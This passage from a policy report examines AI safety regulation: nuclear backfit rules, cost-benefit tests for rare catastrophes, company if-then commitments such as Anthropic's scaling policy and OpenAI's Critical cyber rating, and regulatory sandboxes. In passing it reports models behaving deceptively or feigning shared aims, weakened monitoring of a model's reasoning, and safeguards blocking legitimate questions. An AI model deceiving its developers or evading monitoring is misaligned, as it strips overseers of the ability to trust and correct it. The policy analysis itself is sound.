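Plant owners can challenge the use of an exception. In 2015, NRC staff told the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois to address a possible valve failure, and argued that this was only a matter of compliance. The owner, Exelon, appealed within the agency. In 2016, a review panel concluded that the staff had approved the plants' approach years earlier and was now applying a new standard, and the NRC withdrew the demand.

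### What the backfit rule stopped

There appears to be no overall count of the demands that the backfit rule has stopped or changed, and one would be hard to make because staff may never propose a change they expect to fail. Individual cases show that the rule constrains the NRC without blocking every new requirement. In 1988, the NRC required plants to be able to cope with a total loss of AC power, and justified the requirement as a substantial safety gain worth its cost.

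The decisions after Fukushima were more mixed. NRC staff wanted about 30 reactors of an older design to install filters that would trap radioactive material if operators had to vent gas during a meltdown. The staff admitted that the benefits it could quantify were smaller than the costs, and relied on other arguments, such as the value of a second line of defense. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents but not filters, and in 2015 they ended work on a rule that might have required the filters.

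The backfit rule also shaped a broader set of requirements for extreme events. The draft would have required plants to be able to estimate radiation doses from several damaged reactors or fuel pools at once. The NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* records that a commenter called this an unjustified backfit, and the agency removed the requirement. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to remove a more important provision, which would have required plants to protect their emergency equipment against newly estimated floods and earthquakes. The majority thought the agency could handle those dangers plant by plant, while the two dissenters thought it was discarding one of the main lessons of Fukushima.

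This record is much more balanced than EPA's. One reason is that the NRC does not have to estimate the cost of every milder option before choosing a stricter one. Another is that its test applies only above a level of safety that the agency must guarantee anyway. That level exists because the NRC had written detailed requirements for licensed plants long before 1985. A new AI regulator would have no comparable requirements. If legislators imposed a backfit rule soon after a frontier law took effect, they might lock in a weak first set of duties and make every improvement pass a cost-benefit test.

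### When the harm is rare and enormous

EPA could estimate asbestos deaths because many thousands of people had already fallen ill from breathing in the fibers. Frontier AI laws mainly address disasters that have not happened, which makes a cost-benefit test far less stable.

Suppose a rule costs AI developers $200 million a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion in damage. Its expected annual benefit is that loss multiplied by the reduction in the catastrophe's annual probability. If the rule cuts the probability by 1 in 1,000, the benefit is $1 billion a year, five times the cost. If it cuts the probability by 1 in 10,000, the benefit is $100 million, half the cost. The rule breaks even if it cuts the probability by 1 in 5,000.

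Experience would not settle which figure is right. The chance of a century without a catastrophe is about 90% if the annual risk is 1 in 1,000, and about 99% if it is 1 in 10,000, so such a century would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Two competent analysts could easily disagree by a factor of ten, and whether the rule was legal would depend on whose estimate was used.

The assumed size of the disaster matters as much. If a disaster caused a total loss of $1 billion, which is SB 53's threshold for property damage, a rule costing $200 million a year would have to cut the disaster's annual probability by 20 percentage points to break even. The case for an expensive rule depends almost entirely on the largest and least likely disasters, for which the evidence is weakest.

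The NRC has faced a real version of this problem with used fuel, which plants keep in pools of water. If a crowded pool lost its water, the fuel could catch fire and contaminate a large area. Moving older fuel into dry casks sooner would reduce the damage. In 2013, NRC staff calculated that such a fire was so unlikely that faster transfer would improve safety only slightly and would not be worth the cost. But when they combined several of their more pessimistic assumptions, the benefits exceeded the costs. The commissioners accepted the staff's recommendation in 2014 and did not require the change.

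Edwin Lyman, Michael Schoeppner and Frank von Hippel objected in *Science* in 2017 that the NRC's analysis had left out terrorist attacks and any damage more than 50 miles from the plant. They thought a bad fire could cost about $2 trillion. That figure is open to dispute, but excluding damage beyond 50 miles determines much of the result in advance.

A requirement to show that harm is likely would be even worse suited to AI. The House's draft chemicals bill would let EPA's risk evaluations consider only hazards and exposures "more likely than not" to result in an unreasonable risk. A lenient court could require only that the risk be likely, not the injury. On a stricter reading, a similar clause in an AI law would keep regulators from considering any catastrophe with less than an even chance of happening. Congress has used lower standards elsewhere. The toxic waste cleanup law covers substances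 that "may present substantial danger." In August 2026, a federal appeals court upheld EPA's listing of two long-lasting industrial chemicals under that law, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* (2026).

### The case for estimating anyway

Defenders of these tests reply that having to produce even an uncertain estimate disciplines a regulator, because it must state assumptions that outsiders can challenge, as Lyman and his colleagues did with the 50-mile limit. NRC staff guidance defends formal review of backfits on similar grounds, saying that it ensures "discipline, predictability, and optimal use" of the agency's and the plants' resources. Without estimates, nobody would have noticed that the asbestos shingle ban cost so much per life saved, or asked how replacement brakes would affect drivers' safety.

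Analysis can also support stricter rules. In the 1980s EPA found that the health benefits of removing most of the lead from gasoline far exceeded the cost, and it cut the permitted amount by about 90%. The studies themselves are cheap. An old review posted by EPA (2018) puts the average cost of 15 of the agency's own analyses at $685,000, about 0.1% of the minimum five-year cost of a major rule. But that figure leaves out delay, which is often the greater burden. EPA spent ten years writing the asbestos rule and lost it in court two years later.

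For rare disasters, the most useful calculation is probably the break-even point. A regulator that can't say whether a rule cuts the risk by 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 can still say that the rule is worthwhile only if the cut is at least 1 in 5,000, and explain why it thinks a cut that large is plausible. White House guidance has long recommended this approach to agencies that can't quantify a rule's benefits. A break-even figure gives legislators and the public something definite to argue about. It works much less well as a pass-or-fail test in court, because judges have no better way of choosing the probability than the regulator does.

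The defenders' argument therefore supports making a regulator publish its estimates more than it supports letting courts strike down every rule whose benefits are unproved. The 1976 chemicals law let courts strike down such rules. Under a similar law, an AI regulator that wanted to require outside audits would have to estimate how much danger would remain if companies only published their safety frameworks, then how much would remain if they also reported incidents, and so on up to audits. Nobody could produce those numbers today, so a company could avoid audits just by pointing out that the regulator had guessed.

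No enacted frontier AI law appears to require a regulator to prove that a new rule's benefits justify its costs, although the FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill, contains a standard that weighs benefits against risks. California's SB 53 gives agencies so little rulemaking power that such a test would have little to restrain. The EU's AI Act directs the Commission to update the compute threshold when technology requires it, but doesn't make the update depend on comparing costs and benefits.

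New York has more use for a cost-benefit test, because its new AI office can add reporting and publication duties by regulation. The state's general rulemaking law already requires agencies to publish a rule's expected costs and benefits and the alternatives they considered, but the benefits don't have to exceed the costs. Legislators who wanted a firmer limit could require the office to show a substantial safety gain before it adds a duty, with an exception for serious and urgent dangers. They would have to specify in the statute the level of safety the office must ensure regardless of cost, which no American frontier AI law yet does.

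## If-then commitments in company policies and in law

A cost-benefit test requires a regulator to estimate how likely a disaster is before imposing a duty. An if-then commitment postpones the argument over likelihood until a model gains a particular dangerous ability. AI companies have included such commitments in their own safety policies since 2023. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI built models that met or approached the conditions they had set, so there is now some evidence of how well companies keep these commitments.

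### Karnofsky's proposal

Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer must delay releasing the model or stop developing it further. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

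Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on an if-then commitment. Someone who expects models to help terrorists build weapons soon would expect the safeguards to take effect soon, while someone who thinks this will never happen would expect developers to pay for little more than testing. Under a frontier AI law built this way, a developer of harmless models would have few duties, no matter how much computing power it used.

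The two sides still have to agree on how dangerous capability X would be and what the safeguards are worth. They also need a reliable way to tell whether a model has X. When tests are inconclusive, always requiring developers to apply the safeguards would disadvantage skeptics, and never requiring it would disadvantage people worried about the danger.

### The parts of a commitment

A usable if-then commitment needs a trigger, a test, a safeguard, a deadline and someone to judge whether its terms are met. Karnofsky's main example of a trigger is a model's ability to advise people on making chemical or biological weapons.

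The trigger is a model's ability to guide a malicious person so well that he has a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If the imagined person had a doctorate in virology, he would need less help, so a weaker model would meet the trigger and the safeguards would apply sooner.

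In the ideal test, researchers would give recruits basic equipment and a model, tell them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could use a harmless germ that poses similar laboratory problems, but this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the model's part over chat, note where novices need help, and turn those exchanges into quick automated tests. When Karnofsky wrote, most tests were simpler than these, and many consisted only of questions about biology or chemistry. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but passing one is only weak evidence that it is dangerous, because answering questions is easier than coaching a novice through months of laboratory work.

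The developer may release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and must store its weights so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal them.

The developer must have both safeguards in place before it releases or even stores a model with this ability, whenever that happens. Because tests are imprecise, Karnofsky suggests acting when a model seems close to having it.

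A company with a voluntary policy judges its own compliance. Karnofsky expected outside auditors to take over some of this work, and thought regulation might follow in as little as about two years, once companies had learned which tests and safeguards were practical. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large profits.

### Anthropic's first set of safeguards

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which mainly protect against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

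The company had not found that Opus 4 met the trigger. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the policy required stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had not concluded this about Opus 4. The outcome therefore depended on who had the burden of proof, much as it did for new drugs and old chemicals in the theory of McCubbins and colleagues.

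Anthropic added classifiers, programs that check what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous exchanges. It also used more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorize access to the model's weights and limiting outgoing data so that the large weights file would be slow to steal. The safeguards stayed close to the danger that had justified them, because the classifiers were designed to catch extended help with building a weapon, not isolated facts such as the chemical formula for sarin.

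Anthropic later said it had introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. But eight days before it released Opus 4, a new version of the policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the weights. The company reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to it. The argument is sensible, but an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because the argument was right or because the launch was close. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* also left unresolved a separate complaint that Anthropic had changed an earlier commitment before the release. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether a company technically breaks a promise if it changes the promise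 first.

Meeting a trigger also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards work. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers and raised its estimate of the past risk as a result.

### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows which parts of the commitment changed.

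| Version | Main changes to the conditional promises | Parts affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced preset tests with a written case that a model is far from the threshold; stopped treating the ability to survive and copy itself as an automatic trigger; added a trigger for AI research | Trigger, test |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a trigger for help to state weapons programs; dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Trigger, test |
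| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Safeguard |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Stopped promising to meet its standards whatever rivals did | Safeguard, deadline |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified that the AI research trigger measures overall progress, not researchers' productivity | Trigger |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Judge |
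| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the trigger for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Trigger |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Ruled out meeting the AI research trigger when overall progress is steady or slowing | Trigger |

Some of these changes, such as new triggers and outside reviews, gave the company more to do rather than weakening the policy, so even a voluntary policy went through something like duty growth. Some revisions also fixed mistakes. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance.

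Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made the largest change. Under version 2.2, the company could release or store a model only if the model was far below the threshold or had the required safeguards. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that the company cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

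Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This will rarely happen while several laboratories are close to the frontier. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, but its own safeguards are weaker. This situation can't arise if even one of those competitors has failed to contain the risk.

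Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: governments had moved slowly, a single company could not meet the strictest security standards without government help, and the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended.

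### A trigger met by expectation

The AI research trigger was even more ambiguous. Anthropic added it because models that speed up AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. A model meets the trigger if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. An observed or expected doubling of the normal rate of progress also meets it, if automation plausibly explains much of the increase and further acceleration seems likely.

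Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years would produce an 81-fold gain, so a company would need to achieve that in one year to meet the trigger.

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

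Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In Anthropic's example, that would be a gain of about 76 times in a year instead of 81, a difference that no existing test could measure reliably. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

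METR then estimated from newer data that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The threshold is in the middle of that range. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

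Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe these risks to investors. On November 2 it told them that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it reported that a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. As Zinner points out, the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

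Safeguards can start earlier if an expectation is enough to meet the trigger. By the time test results show that progress has doubled, the research behind it has already happened, so safeguards come late. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously missed a significant acceleration. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Zinner notes that the redactions covered forecasts for future models.

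Meeting this trigger does not require a pause. The company plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It had started the security projects by April. The policy also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers models past the threshold. Under the industry recommendations, which are much stricter, a developer should make a strong case that neither a state-backed team nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe.

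### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has changed in a similar way. The original version, as Karnofsky describes it, rated models low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards brought its rating down to medium. It could keep developing a model only if safeguards brought the rating down to high, so a critical rating came close to requiring OpenAI to stop development.

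On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Astra built working attacks on a browser and on the core of an operating system in expert-led tests.

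The current framework requires stronger safeguards at this level, including during development, but lets the company continue. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused Astra about a month before releasing it because the model had triggered safety protocols. The trigger led to a delay and extra precautions, roughly as Karnofsky's formula calls for. But under the original rule, OpenAI would have had to lower the model's rating by two levels before release. Nobody knows whether it would have succeeded, because the company no longer scores models that way. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI described, but InfoQ notes that the company also reported a substantial decline in its ability to monitor Astra's written reasoning.

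### From company policy to law

Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and governments have used them as a basis for regulation. So far, lawmakers have made such frameworks compulsory but left companies to choose the triggers.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities and the safeguards they apply. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek a fine from a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for setting its thresholds too high.

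This gives companies a reason to promise less, since only a broken promise can lead to a fine. Anthropic's policy refers to "separate compliance frameworks" for laws such as SB 53, so the promises in the policy itself may have little legal force. California's ban on materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk might still cover some of those promises.

The EU's code of practice is more demanding. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define measurable tiers of risk based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They must describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when they will reach the next one. Every signatory must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory may go ahead with a model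 only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria, and it must send its reasoning to the AI Office before putting the model on the market.

The EU's code of practice leaves companies to choose their own triggers, the levels of ability at which safeguards become compulsory. But the AI Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks whether or not they sign the code, so the Commission can challenge a company whose triggers are too weak, whereas California can only hold a developer to the triggers that developer chose. The Commission's power makes the EU's rules less likely to cover too little, but it also lets officials demand more over time without changing the text.

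### How well the device limits scope

If-then commitments have kept most safeguards tied to particular dangers, but they have not delayed those safeguards for long. In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that even the best models could not yet pose catastrophic risks of this kind. Anthropic switched on its weapons safeguards eight months later. OpenAI's Critical rating and Anthropic's announcement about AI research came ten weeks apart in the autumn of 2026. A legislature that had enacted similar triggers in 2024 might have expected years to pass before any were met, but developers and regulators would have been dealing with several at once. Lawmakers should therefore estimate the cost of the safeguards as if they will soon apply.

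If-then commitments also cover only some dangers. Karnofsky thinks they suit a small number of discrete catastrophes that developers can prevent in advance. They work less well for harm that builds up over many smaller incidents, such as a long series of frauds, where he thinks it may be better to watch for trouble and react.

Some safety advocates doubt that anyone will honor a trigger once it is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes commitments people might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close, and companies have not paused. One reply is that people in 2020 would have chosen some bad triggers, since a model can deceive testers in an experiment without being able to do much damage. Anthropic made a similar judgment about self-copying when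 it decided that the abilities it had first named did not require ASL-3 safeguards. It may have been right, but a trigger offers little protection if the company can reach that conclusion on its own whenever a model approaches the trigger.

The same disagreement arose over the 2026 rewrite. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Karnofsky, who was by then at Anthropic and had led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its policy, but he accepted that it was responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding promise to pause. His 2024 paper partly supports him, because it suggested letting companies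 drop their commitments if a less careful rival was about to overtake them. But it also said that a developer without the right safeguards should not release or even store a dangerous model, which readers could easily have taken as a promise to stop.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answers that a company should still face consequences for breaking a promise, even if breaking it was the right decision. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are reasons to be wary of voluntary triggers. Kaplan's argument is really an argument for legislation, since a law can bind competitors too, at least within its territory.

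Karnofsky acknowledges that some people who doubt the danger think nobody can usefully weigh the costs and benefits of a new technology in advance. Doubters can also point to Opus 4, whose users sometimes had legitimate questions blocked because of a danger that Anthropic had not confirmed. The best reply is that the safeguards were narrow and provisional, and Anthropic said it might remove them if it found that the model was below the threshold. But by early 2026 its tests still could not show whether its newer models were below the threshold, and ASL-3 remained in place. A precautionary safeguard can easily become permanent if nobody can prove it unnecessary.

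A legislature could solve some of these problems by writing the trigger into the statute, but that would lock in a definition that experts keep changing. Anthropic has reworded its AI research trigger at least three times since 2024 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize." It would probably be better for the statute to name an outside judge, set a deadline, limit each safeguard to a named danger and say what happens when the tests are inconclusive. For example, the safeguard could apply for a year and then require new evidence to continue. An agency could revise the trigger within limits set by a purpose clause. The FRONTIER Act would also take the decision away from companies, by letting the government issue emergency orders after an official finding.

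## Regulatory sandboxes in finance and AI

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes existing rules for chosen firms for a limited time to see what happens. An if-then commitment, by contrast, adds duties only once a developer's model becomes dangerous. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox to applicants in June 2016, and more than 50 countries have since set up their own. Several American states and the EU have extended the idea to AI.

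### From application to exit

To enter the FCA's regulatory sandbox, a firm has to convince the regulator that its financial product is genuinely new, would benefit consumers and is ready to test, and that the firm needs the sandbox. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* count "significant regulatory compliance resource" against an applicant, since a firm with plenty of compliance staff can probably work out the rules for itself.

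According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff screen each application in two or three weeks, and a panel of senior officials aims to decide within another 8 to 12 weeks. A successful firm gets a case officer and about four weeks to prepare for the test, which usually lasts six months. The firm then has three months to submit a final report. If the test went well, the firm can ask the FCA to lift any restrictions on its license.

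The FCA waives less than the word "sandbox" suggests. In the first year, it most often used restricted authorization, a license that lets a start-up serve only the customers in its test. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, the regulator can also tell a firm how it would interpret a rule, waive or modify its own rules, or promise in a letter not to discipline the firm over the test. It can't waive national or international law, and its letters don't protect a firm from customers' claims. Some start-ups hoped to underwrite insurance in the sandbox, but many could not meet the ordinary requirements for becoming an insurer.

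Firms in a sandbox also take on safeguards that other companies don't have. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes companies that sent money abroad using digital currencies and had to promise full refunds if the money went missing. Another firm guaranteed to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value, and the FCA made it hold extra capital to cover those loans. In most tests of automated financial advice, a qualified adviser checked the output.

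### What happened to the firms

In the sandbox's first year, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 ran tests. By July 2019, the FCA had accepted 118 of 375 applicants.

The main evaluation is *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. Firms entered the sandbox in five groups between 2016 and 2019, so the study could compare the money a firm raised before and after entry with the money raised over the same months by firms that entered later. The core sample was 56 small firms and excluded subsidiaries of large companies and firms with poor data.

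Entry to the sandbox was followed by a 15% rise in capital raised, or about $700,000 over two years. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points from an average of 6.1%, an increase of about half. The effect was strongest in the first year and faded after two. Small and young firms saw most of the gain, while large firms raised no more than before. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained about half as much as the rest, which suggests that much of the benefit came from free advice on the rules.

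The researchers also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered. This comparison gave almost the same funding result. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60% of the others.

These results have some weaknesses. The FCA picks firms that seem innovative and well prepared, and such firms might have done better anyway. It doesn't name the firms it rejects, so researchers can't compare them with the ones it narrowly accepted. Firms may also have put off raising money until they had a place, as Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge. The two headline figures are also hard to reconcile. If the chance of raising money rises by half and deals stay the same size, the average amount should rise by about half, not 15%. Because most quarters have no deals, the formula behind the 15% figure adds one to every amount before taking its logarithm,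 which makes the result depend on the units used to count the money. Other methods gave similar answers, but the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, also found benefits that spread beyond the participants (positive externalities). Neither result shows whether a sandbox keeps regulation narrow, because a firm can raise more money without any change in the rules.

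### Whether any rules went away

A sandbox limits scope creep only if the regulator learns from a waiver that a rule is unnecessary and then drops or narrows it for everyone. There is little evidence that this has happened in finance. In its 2017 report, the FCA promised that lessons from the tests would feed into policymaking, but it didn't name any rule it had changed as a result.

The Digital Securities Sandbox, a newer British scheme that opened in 2024, has a clearer route from test to law. Firms in the sandbox trade and settle securities under temporarily modified legislation, and the Treasury can make the changes permanent after reporting to Parliament on the results.

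Few companies seem to have used the financial sandboxes run by American states, though nobody appears to publish an overall count. Arizona opened the first in 2018 and admitted only about ten companies in its first two years. A state's waiver doesn't change federal law or the law of other states, so it is of little use to a company that wants customers across the country. The Utah Legislature (2021) created a general sandbox and told the office in charge of it to look for laws that the state could waive, suspend or amend. The Utah Legislature (2022) then abolished the separate sandboxes run by the state's commerce and insurance departments and let financial firms into the general one.

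### Utah's agreements with AI companies

Utah set up an AI office in 2024 with its own sandbox. A company signs a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with the office and the agency whose rule blocks its product. The agreement lets the company use the product despite that rule. It can also limit the number of users, reduce fines or give the company time to fix a violation before any penalty. All other laws still apply. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

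Utah's first three agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers; Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions; and Doctronic, which renews prescriptions (JD Supra, *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later signed one with Legion Health for renewals of psychiatric drugs. By October 2026, Nolla and August AI also had pilots (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*), and two of the state's big hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, had joined (KPCW, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). All of these participants work in health care, and none is a frontier developer.

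Doctronic has caused the most controversy. Utah law normally requires a doctor to issue prescriptions, but the agreement excuses the company from licensing rules for a year so its AI can renew prescriptions for 192 low-risk drugs, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox*. The chatbot questions the patient, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and sends difficult cases to a doctor. In the first phase, doctors reviewed every renewal, but the company expected to drop that step soon.

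The state's medical licensing board found out about the program from the news. In the spring of 2026, 11 of its members asked the AI office to stop the program, because drugs can have side effects and interactions that an automatic renewal might miss. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the five-member panel overseeing the pilot included AI specialists but no doctors. The office refused to suspend the program. According to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), the office found Doctronic to be "operating safely at the standard of care" and rated the reported incidents as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Much of the evidence came from Doctronic, which compared its system's decisions with those of the supervising doctors and sent the office the results.

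A clean record in a small test is also weak evidence about rare errors. If 3 in every 1,000 renewals led to a serious mistake, a test of 1,000 renewals would still have about a 5% chance of showing none. At that rate, a service that handled a million renewals a year would make about 3,000 serious mistakes.

Utah now lets companies keep sandbox exceptions for longer. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) kept the initial term at 12 months but allowed two 12-month extensions instead of one, so an exception can now last up to three years. To qualify, a company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, a plan to monitor and reduce the risks, and suitable limits on the test's size and length. It must also show "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh" the risks, which is a weaker standard than the law has required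 EPA or the NRC to meet when they add a rule on cost-benefit grounds.

The sandbox has also led to new regulation. The AI office chose mental health chatbots as its first subject of study, and in 2025 the legislature required their suppliers to disclose that users are talking to an AI and barred them from selling users' health information. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes the office as studying where the state might need more rules. On November 24, 2026, the office published a draft bill on AI in medicine. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) explains that the draft has a category for systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review" by a clinician, and that companies would be held responsible as health care providers and could not escape malpractice claims. The bill would loosen the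 licensing law that Doctronic needed an exception from and add duties for every company like Doctronic.

### Texas, the EU and Congress

The Texas sandbox began in January 2026 under the state's new AI act. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2*, the Department of Information Resources runs it with an AI Council, which also looks for regulations that hinder innovation and makes recommendations to the legislature. It isn't clear which companies have used the sandbox.

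The EU's AI Act requires every member country to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other members. The deadline was August 2, 2026, until the Digital Omnibus postponed it by a year. The Act still applies inside a sandbox, where a company works on a system under supervision before selling it. If the company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined for breaking the Act during the test, but it remains liable for any harm it causes. Spain, which started early, chose 12 projects in 2025 and used what it learned to write compliance guides.

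Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would create a much more powerful scheme for federal rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* cites Utah as a forerunner. Companies would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a two-year waiver, renewable up to a total of ten years. The agency enforcing the rule would decide first. But Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* quotes a warning from the advocacy group Public Citizen that a waiver would take effect automatically if the agency didn't act within 90 days, and that the White House office could overrule a refusal. The office could also ask Congress to repeal or amend rules through a fast-track process.

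| Scheme | What it can relax | Longest term | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial sandbox | The FCA's own rules and enforcement | Usually six months | FCA |
| Utah | State laws and rules named in an agreement | Three years | AI office and the agency concerned |
| Texas | State laws and rules, but not the AI act's own bans | Three years, or longer for good cause | Department of Information Resources |
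| EU national sandboxes | Fines under the AI Act | Depends on the plan | National authority |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Federal regulations and guidance | Ten years | Federal agency, then the White House |

The SANDBOX Act would expire after 12 years. Legisletter's *S. 2750* counts from the start of the program, while Steptoe's *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI* counts from the act's passage, which could be up to a year earlier. The latest action Legisletter lists is the bill's referral to committee on September 10, 2025. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, Cruz will have to reintroduce it.

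### Finding needless rules, or making exceptions

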